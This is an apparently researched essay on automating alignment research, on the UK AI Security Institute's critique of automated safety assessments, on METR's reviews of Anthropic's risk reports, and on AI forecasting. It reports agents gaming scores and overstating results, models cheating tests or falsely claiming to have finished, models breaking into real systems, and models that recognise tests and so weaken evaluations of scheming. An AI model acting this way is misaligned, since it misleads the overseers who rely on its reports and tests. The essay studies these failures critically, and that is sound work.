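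Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

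The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the experiments. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers had judged them well or would have rejected any paper.

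Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. But a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so they weren't specific to one company's model.

Agents do not always succeed, even when they have a score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Each had a clear measure of success and 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

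Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs to get a lucky score, and in their write-ups both overstated how new and useful their methods were. Two later models couldn't fully match the human paper, though they had probably seen it in training.

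The result may differ from April's because the agents had to beat a stronger baseline. April's was fairly weak, since it came from two people tuning old methods for a week, whereas Epoch AI chose a new method that had already proved successful. A clear score lets an agent search quickly, but the agent still has to find a good idea. Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for a lack of "research taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas will work. The Epoch AI result is evidence against that, at least for problems where the easy improvements have already been made.

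Newer models may do better, and Owen and Bye stress that recent ones score far higher than those of a year earlier. Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the latest models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

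### The work that becomes more valuable

In Anthropic's experiments, the agents took over proposing methods, running them, reading the results and trying again. People still chose the problem, built the test and decided whether to believe the score. Automation makes choosing the problem and building the test more valuable. A good benchmark for deception used to help a few teams compare a handful of methods, but a group of agents can now use it to compare 150 in two days. A flawed benchmark also does more damage now, because the agents will find the flaw and fill the leaderboard with methods that exploit it.

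Software companies have run into a similar problem with checking. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms, comparing those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that hadn't yet. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' output of finished software rose by less. Colleagues spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back for changes. Programming and alignment research both depend on somebody noticing when plausible work is wrong, but a bad alignment method may not crash the way bad software does.

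Wen and colleagues describe the benefit as freeing people for vaguer and riskier research that needs human judgement. That is plausible for an experienced researcher with a backlog of such ideas, but less clear for a newcomer, who may need to spend weeks tuning other people's methods before they can tell a good result from a lucky one. If laboratories stop paying people to do that, they may later have too few people who can design the tests.

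The agents don't compete much with researchers for money. The April experiment cost $18,000, which would pay for three weeks of one person's time at $150 an hour. But larger experiments could compete with other research for chips. Each August attempt took half an hour on one chip, but Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will show up only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would require many long runs. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. As with Elicit, capabilities researchers can also use the same agents.

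The title of the August paper includes an important qualifier, "well-characterized", which the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out. The agents had something to improve because people had already noticed each failure, described it and built several ways to measure it. Research without such measures is also riskier to hand over to agents, because people may not notice the agents' mistakes.

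Chen and colleagues suggest using AI for some of this earlier work as well. One system could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Another could predict which experiments are worth running, which would save computing power when each experiment takes days. They also propose a forecaster that would use past generations of models to predict which new failures the next generation is likely to develop, so that people can build the tests in time.

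These would be epistemic tools that make automated alignment research more useful, and the forecaster would be the most valuable of them if it worked. Researchers could test it by asking it to predict a recent model's faults without telling it what they already know about that model. The test would work only for kinds of failure that some earlier model had already shown, so a forecaster that did well on it could still miss a kind that first appears in a far more capable system.

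## The UK AI Security Institute's warning about automated safety assessments

Anthropic's agents raised scores on tests that people had built for them. Before a company deploys a new model, somebody still has to decide whether good scores mean the model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research by AI agents could make this decision catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The paper is by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

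The plan they criticise works in stages, like Carlsmith's safety loop. People first check that today's agents aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents then help make the next generation safe, and people hand over more of the work each time.

Every stage has to end in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next system is to be free of scheming. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. For the plan to continue, the estimated risk must be low and the estimates must be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the systems given a 99% chance of being safe are safe. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of stages. If each assessment independently had a 2% chance of approving an unsafe system, the chance of this happening at least once in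 ten generations would be about 18%.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the research looks convincing and the assessment shows a low risk, but both are wrong. The plan would also fail if people and agents found no way to make the next system safe, but then people would know they had failed.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts can verify success and agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, while others are fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though few people could define exactly what makes it so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging the answers of more judges reduces random errors but doesn't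 remove errors that the judges share.

Producing a safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. One is working out what an experiment implies about the safety of a powerful AI system. Researchers can't safely test such a system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, or small models deliberately made deceptive. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the lies told by a small model trained to lie. Somebody must then judge how well the detector would work on a far more capable model that had learned to deceive by itself, and no experiment settles that.

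Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgements of this kind. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret what the model does.

The other task is to combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate, which is difficult because the pieces are rarely independent.

### Ten tests and one shared assumption

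Suppose a company runs ten tests on a new model. A safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, so a safe model is three times as likely to pass each test. If the tests are independent, a safe model is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all ten.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the model can't recognise a test. If that assumption is false, an unsafe model can behave well whenever somebody is checking, and it passes as often as a safe one. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the probability that an unsafe model passes all ten tests is

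0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A safe model passes all ten tests with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Ten passes therefore favour safety by only about 10 to 1. A company that initially gave the model a 20% chance of being unsafe should now put that chance at 1 in 41. If it wrongly treated the tests as independent, it would put the chance at about 1 in 236,000.

The shared assumption reduces the weight of a single pass only from 3:1 to 2.5:1, so someone who checked the tests one at a time would hardly notice the problem. Almost all of the error comes from how the company combined the results.

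| Tests passed | Odds for safety if the tests are independent | With a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false | With a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 | 71 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, further tests of the same kind cannot push the odds above 10 to 1, however many are run. Tests that depend on a different assumption help more. If five tests depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, passing all ten favours safety by about 93 to 1.

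Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Other overlaps come from the people and agents doing the work, because reviewers can share biases and copies of one model share everything they learned in training. The overlaps can also change suddenly. A new model might learn to influence its own training to protect its goals, and every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

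METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The warning came in a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by the model.

### Why mistakes by AI researchers may be harder to catch

People also make mistakes in research and miss the mistakes of others. Bowkis and colleagues think this will be worse with AI-made research, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 80. The developer trains it on the reviewers' comments until it makes only 10 of the mistakes they can catch, but it still makes the 20 they miss. The research now has 30 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers miss two-thirds of them instead of a fifth, so their approval is a poorer guide to how many are left.

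Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. An agent that builds a secret test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", which would warn the model being tested. A reviewer can look for revealing file names. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, so the warning could be somewhere no reviewer would check.

The amount of research is another difficulty. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce bad behaviour produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them. Reviewers with so much to read may hurry, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden overlaps. Eventually the argument that a superintelligence is safe might depend on concepts that no person can understand.

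Plenty of evidence shows that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so the figures don't show that AI mistakes are harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they are, based on general considerations rather than measurements. They suggest an experiment in which one agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a team with AI help tries to find them. That would be useful, though deliberate errors may not resemble accidental ones.

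Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents gives some idea of what such a failure looks like. A misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during cybersecurity tests, and they had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three. Only while gathering material for METR did staff notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

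Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about simple oversights, but it is weaker evidence about any behaviour that Claude tends to excuse, because Claude was judging transcripts of other Claude models.

### Why a wrong assessment may be final

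Science has often recovered from bad collective judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887, and Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, led physicists to abandon this idea. Fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, correct themselves less reliably.

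Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, because a company that trusts a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument applies once a system is capable enough for its first serious misbehaviour to be irreversible. It doesn't yet apply to ordinary errors. Anthropic could investigate its four incidents and notify the companies affected, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning.

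A company could release such a system in stages, with little access at first, and learn from what it did. This would catch a system that misbehaves at every opportunity, but not one that waits for more access, which is the kind a test for scheming is supposed to find. So agents would need to be good at the hard-to-supervise parts of safety research before anyone had seen how their conclusions turned out.

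### Training on easier tasks

One way to get such agents is generalisation, which Carlsmith also wanted researchers to study. A skill learned on tasks people can check may carry over to tasks they can't. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. The two tasks seem similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models lie.

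But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. Its developers would have trouble finding this out, because they would have to judge the new test it designed, and they couldn't judge that kind of work in the first place.

Some developers expect that training models on more and more checkable tasks will improve them at everything else too. Models have become good at writing, which has no clear standard of success, and this seems to support that expectation. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably, so developers can train for it directly. They conclude that progress in writing is poor evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

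A theory that predicts when a model's skill will carry over could make generalisation trustworthy. So could a better way to judge the difficult task itself. For practice, researchers could take tasks that experts find easy to judge and novices find hard, give the novices AI help, and see whether they reach the experts' answers. They could also use finished research projects that a model hasn't seen. Both provide correct answers to compare with, though helping a novice match an expert may be much easier than helping the best experts judge a superintelligence.

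### Breaking the assessment into parts

The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which people judge a difficult question by answering easier parts of it. One difficulty is that the parts can also be fuzzy. A safety assessment might include judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next real model. Experts could disagree about that even in isolation. Splitting the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

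Combining the answers is harder still. In Ought's film-review experiment, a claim passed only if every step in the argument passed. Debate likewise treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so judges need to examine only the step the two sides disagree on. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities from overlapping evidence. In the ten-test example, judges could examine every test, estimate its weight almost correctly and still report odds of 59,000 to 1 when the correct odds are 10 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing method of scalable oversight handles this satisfactorily. Their conclusion carries some weight because Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, helped to invent debate, one of the methods they criticise.

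Companies could also choose and train their judges more carefully, or have agents point out the most important decisions in a long piece of work. The authors expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

### Tools for weighing evidence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from forecasters and safety engineers, who also have to combine overlapping evidence. One is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which conclusions depend on which assumptions and how strongly. For the ten tests, a single box labelled "the model can't recognise a test" would have arrows to all ten results.

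An AI tool that read thousands of papers and drew this diagram would be an epistemic tool and also a direct input to alignment research, because it could show researchers which assumption to investigate next. If their investigation cut the chance that the shared assumption was false from 10% to 1%, a fifth test would raise the odds for safety from 45 to 71 instead of from 9 to 9.6. The tool would make each extra test worth more, so the tool and the tests would be complements in the sense of the budget example. The tool would do the reading and cross-referencing, which nobody can do for thousands of papers, and researchers would decide how far to trust each assumption.

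How much people could rely on the tool depends on what they ask it. If it lists the papers that rely on a certain assumption, a person can check the list by reading a few of them. But if it reports that the papers share no other important assumption, or that a known assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, checking the answer requires the same flawed judgement as the safety assessment.

Developers could train such a tool on groups of related events with known outcomes, which Bowkis and colleagues propose using to test whether agents can combine overlapping evidence. Elections would be one source, because when polls underestimate a party in one region, they often underestimate it in others. A forecaster that treats the regions as independent will be far too confident about the national result, and comparing its forecasts with the vote count will show this. But the problem of generalisation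 arises again, because a tool that can account for correlated polling errors may not be able to do the same for correlated errors in alignment experiments.

Another proposal is for an agent to periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these studies alone, and the developer would reward the first agent when the predictions were right. Human reviewers might then have five studies to check instead of five thousand. However, this reward favours agreement with the original papers, so if all of them shared a false assumption, a perfect summary would contain it too. Asking an agent to pick out the most important papers would also reduce the reading, but people would then depend on its judgement of importance.

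Like the tools Forethought wants, these would also compete with alignment research for its most experienced people.

### Failures that already have benchmarks

Chen and colleagues cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues and reply that their own work is comparatively safe to automate. Each method's success was measured on benchmarks fixed in advance, so nobody had to rely on an open-ended judgement of the agents' reasoning.

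This is a good defence of the experiment, and the two papers hardly disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to work on measurable targets early in automation, while people choose the targets and interpret the results. Chen and colleagues also say that their trial on a commercial model doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

Their reply covers only what the benchmark measures. A score can show that one training method reduces measured deception more than another, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the kinds of deception that matter.

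Training against a benchmark can even make that judgement harder. Suppose an unsafe model used to pass a test 30% of the time but has learned what the test rewards and now passes 80% of the time, while a safe model still passes 90% of the time. The safe model used to be three times as likely to pass as the unsafe one, and is now only 1.1 times as likely. The company's score has improved, but the test now barely helps it tell safe models from unsafe ones. The hidden benchmarks and simulated audits in the experiment guard against this, but a company needs a steady supply of new ones.

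If agents also build the fresh tests, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the reply no longer applies. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a measure designed by an agent is more likely to contain flaws that people don't spot, and that these flaws will carry over into every later method developed against it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already write overall safety assessments, though not with this much automation. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, among other risks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low".

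The third of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument shows why overlapping evidence matters. Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and an assessment of how those models behave. Anthropic judges that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is therefore stronger than any one line of evidence supports, which is reasonable if the four are mostly independent. But a model that recognised tests could weaken at least two of them, the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of the report and says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes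 Claude's review of the assessment, although Claude's own safety is in question.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined the argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

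Their most serious criticism is that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a company would probably have rated the risk "low" whether or not it was, the rating gives outsiders little information.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

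METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small survey of staff who used the model, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outsider can easily catch a miscounted answer, but careful people can keep disagreeing about how much a staff survey reveals about catastrophic risk.

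More access doesn't always settle such questions. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same assessment, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

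Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. That would also help with the problem of shared assumptions, since scientists outside the industry have different habits of thought and less to gain from fast development. AI tools could help them work through the evidence, preferably tools that don't come from the company under review.

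This matters more as models improve, because METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will not last. Anthropic warns that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, assessments will have to rely on evidence about its alignment and the safeguards around it.

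## Forecasting for AI policy and the dispute over funding it

METR could judge Anthropic's models mainly by what they can do today. A regulator writing a rule that takes effect in two years has to consider the models that will exist then, and usually has to decide before anything has gone wrong. Forecasting tools are meant to help by estimating how likely a harm is. They belong to what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation, and people can check their past forecasts against events. Even so, there was a public argument in 2026 over whether donors should fund forecasting at all.

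### How an AI system makes a forecast

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside software that guides it through research. One of the best belongs to the start-up Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then estimate the probability, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final figure.

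The reasoning can be quite simple. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs test bots that receive a question, a summary of recent news and the exact rules for deciding the answer. Before giving a probability, the bot has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each answer. Metaculus also instructs it to give extra weight to the status quo, on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly.

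Developers run the process several times because any single run may misread the question or miss an important article. If five runs produce 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 60%, the median is 7%, which the outlier barely affects. Some developers also correct for a model's biases, for example by making an overconfident model's most confident forecasts less extreme.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried one of these systems, made by the company FutureSearch, for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026. He asked it how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a figure of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave between 5% and 10%. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but nobody can check the answer until 2040,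 and it may be hard to check even then because the United States doesn't routinely count colds.

### How close AI forecasters are to the best people

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score works out as

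*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The first term depends on how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. Scores can therefore be compared only on the same questions, or after adjusting for difficulty. For example, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, while prices on the betting site Polymarket scored 0.101.

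The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters using Brier scores, where lower is better. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

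Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss a question and keep revising their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

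Good Judgment also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A bot that copies the market can look very skilled, but it will be of little use to a regulator, because most of a regulator's questions have no market.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that they beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where zero is a tie. A gap that small could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

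AI systems can therefore match very good forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he had changed his mind by the following August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that the bots are hard for skilled people to beat, though he works with a company that makes them.

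A good average score doesn't guarantee accuracy where a regulator needs it. A forecaster who puts a risk at 12% when it is really 8% adds only 0.0016 to their expected Brier score. That is less than a tenth of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025, yet an error of this size can change whether a safeguard seems worth its cost.

### When a forecast is worth paying for

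Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 100 that has an 8% chance of happening. A regulator who knows nothing more should leave it out, because the expected harm is only 8.

Now suppose that the regulator can get a better forecast, which will put the risk at either 15% or 1%. The two results are equally likely, and the forecast is accurate in both cases. If the risk is 15%, the regulator should require the safeguard and pay 10 to avoid an expected harm of 15. If the risk is 1%, the regulator should do without it and accept an expected harm of 1. The average cost is

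(10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

The forecast has cut the expected cost from 8 to 5.5, so it is worth up to 2.5.

A regulator with no legal power to require the safeguard gets no benefit from the same forecast, because the expected harm still averages 8 (15 half the time and 1 the other half). A regulator who acts on only one high forecast in five, because consultations or court cases hold up the rest, gets a benefit of 0.5.

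The forecast also loses its value if the safeguard is too expensive or not effective enough. A safeguard that costs 20 isn't worth buying even when the risk is 15%. Neither is one that costs 10 but stops only half of the harm, since it would prevent an expected harm of 7.5 at most.

| Cost of the safeguard | Expected cost without the forecast | Expected cost with the forecast | Value of the forecast |
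|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If engineers reduce the safeguard's cost from 20 to 10, that alone saves nothing, because a regulator without the forecast still wouldn't require the safeguard. The forecast alone also saves nothing while the safeguard costs 20. The forecast and the cheaper safeguard together save 2.5, so forecasting and technical work are strong complements in this example.

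But if the engineers then cut the cost from 8 to 1, the regulator should require the safeguard whatever the forecast. This saves 7 without the forecast and only 3.5 with it. Forecasting and technical work have become substitutes, because the regulator doesn't need to know how large the risk is when the safeguard is very cheap. Forecasts are worth most when the safeguard's expected benefit is close to its cost.

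This assumes the forecast is accurate. If the risk is always 8% and the forecaster alternates between 15% and 1% for no good reason, the regulator buys the safeguard half the time and the average cost rises to 9, which is higher than if the regulator had ignored the forecaster.

Real forecasts can involve much smaller probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The difference is 1,200 expected deaths a year, which could justify a safeguard that had previously seemed too expensive. But the regulator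 would still need somebody to test whether models had reached that level and somebody to build a safeguard that worked.

Technical research can also improve the forecasts. Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together. They also thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Without the trial, they would have had much less evidence for such estimates.

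### The argument for cutting off the money

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction website, started the dispute in 2026 by arguing that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and its donors fund a good deal of AI safety work. The critic estimated that these donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute had received tens of millions, and Metaculus and several other groups had received millions each.

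The critic's main objection was that so much money should have produced visible results by now. Malaria net charities can point to roughly 200,000 lives saved, animal welfare campaigners to hens that no longer live in cages, and people working on AI policy to bills. Forecasting has no similar list of important decisions that it demonstrably improved. A donor may reasonably fund a long shot because success would be worth a great deal, but by the same reasoning must stop if success doesn't come.

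The critic also objected that donors had paid mostly for websites and software, although several forecasting sites already existed and investors were willing to fund more. If forecasts were so useful, one would expect donors to spend most of the money on getting answers to important questions.

The $100 million is the critic's own estimate, given without a full breakdown. Figures for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, give a better idea of the present scale. Its forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, less than 1.6% of the organisation's total for the year, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at over $1 billion. Coefficient Giving closed the fund shortly before the dispute began, but the critic still expected the organisation to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

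Malaria nets are a high standard for any kind of research. A think tank that persuades a government to drop a bad policy can rarely prove that the government wouldn't have dropped it anyway. But the critic asked for examples rather than proof, and an organisation that has received tens of millions of dollars to improve decisions should be able to name some it has improved.

### What outsiders can check

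The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which was then a little over three years old, replied with several examples. Some of the institute's influence is on the public record, but much of the rest is supported only by the institute's own account.

| Example | What is public | What is confidential |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' scaling policies | The institute's study of AI and biological risk | Most details of what the companies decided and how the forecasts affected it |
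| US national security officials | ForecastBench's projection of when AI would match top forecasters | Who took an interest and what they did with it |
| Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites the institute's forecasting tournament | Little, though the funder's remark that the forecasts helped prompt the call was private |
| US and British government agencies | The institute names several that it has briefed | Most of what they discussed |

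The call for benchmarks is the best-documented example. In a tournament about threats to humanity's survival, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests. They also found that progress on those tests wouldn't settle their disagreements about AI's effects on the world. Coefficient Giving then invited proposals for better tests. Here forecasting directly complemented safety research by helping to show which tests would soon stop being informative. The example is weaker because Coefficient Giving is also one of the institute's funders, and a funder is unusually likely to read forecasts it pays for.

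The national security example is weaker. Senior officials were interested in the projection, but the public part of the account doesn't mention any decision that changed as a result.

A scaling policy is a company's own set of rules about which safeguards it needs before it builds or releases a more capable model. Influencing these policies could do a great deal of good or harm. One commenter thought the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. The commenter added that superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, so advice based on their views might have made the policies worse. The chief executive answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That makes it less likely that the institute gave the companies eccentric advice, though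 both groups could still be wrong.

The institute has shown its confidential case studies to its funders, who are therefore better placed to judge them than anyone else. The chief executive suggested that outsiders could use citations as one measure of influence. The *International AI Safety Report* and Stanford's AI Index both cite the institute's research. Citations show that report writers found the forecasts useful, but not that anyone who read the reports made a better decision.

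A researcher who runs a forecasting platform for social scientists proposed a more informative measure. Forecasting groups could pool what they know about confidential projects and estimate what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts inform, and how much they change it. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion a year and uses forecasts for 1% of it. If the forecasts make that $10 million 5% more effective, the gain is worth $500,000. The two percentages, which the groups could measure, are a far better guide to the forecasts' value than the agency's total budget, however impressive that budget would look in a grant report.

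### A safety grant or a measuring instrument

Another commenter noticed that the institute's reply would have almost no content without its AI examples. The commenter argued that forecasting is therefore a branch of AI safety, and that to merit funding it has to do more good than the other grants a safety funder could make.

The chief executive broadly accepted the comparison with other AI grants but saw forecasting as a way of measuring AI. In this view, safety funders should have a category for such measurement, alongside technical research and governance, because good measurements make the other work more effective. The chief executive thought the fairest comparisons would be with organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, and Epoch AI, or with policy think tanks, but admitted that nobody has evaluated the impact of such groups very well.

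Forecasting can be both an input to alignment research and AI governance and a rival to them, because work that supports other work can still compete with it for money. If forecasting is treated as measurement, a funder should look for whether it improves decisions about other grants, but should still compare it with those grants.

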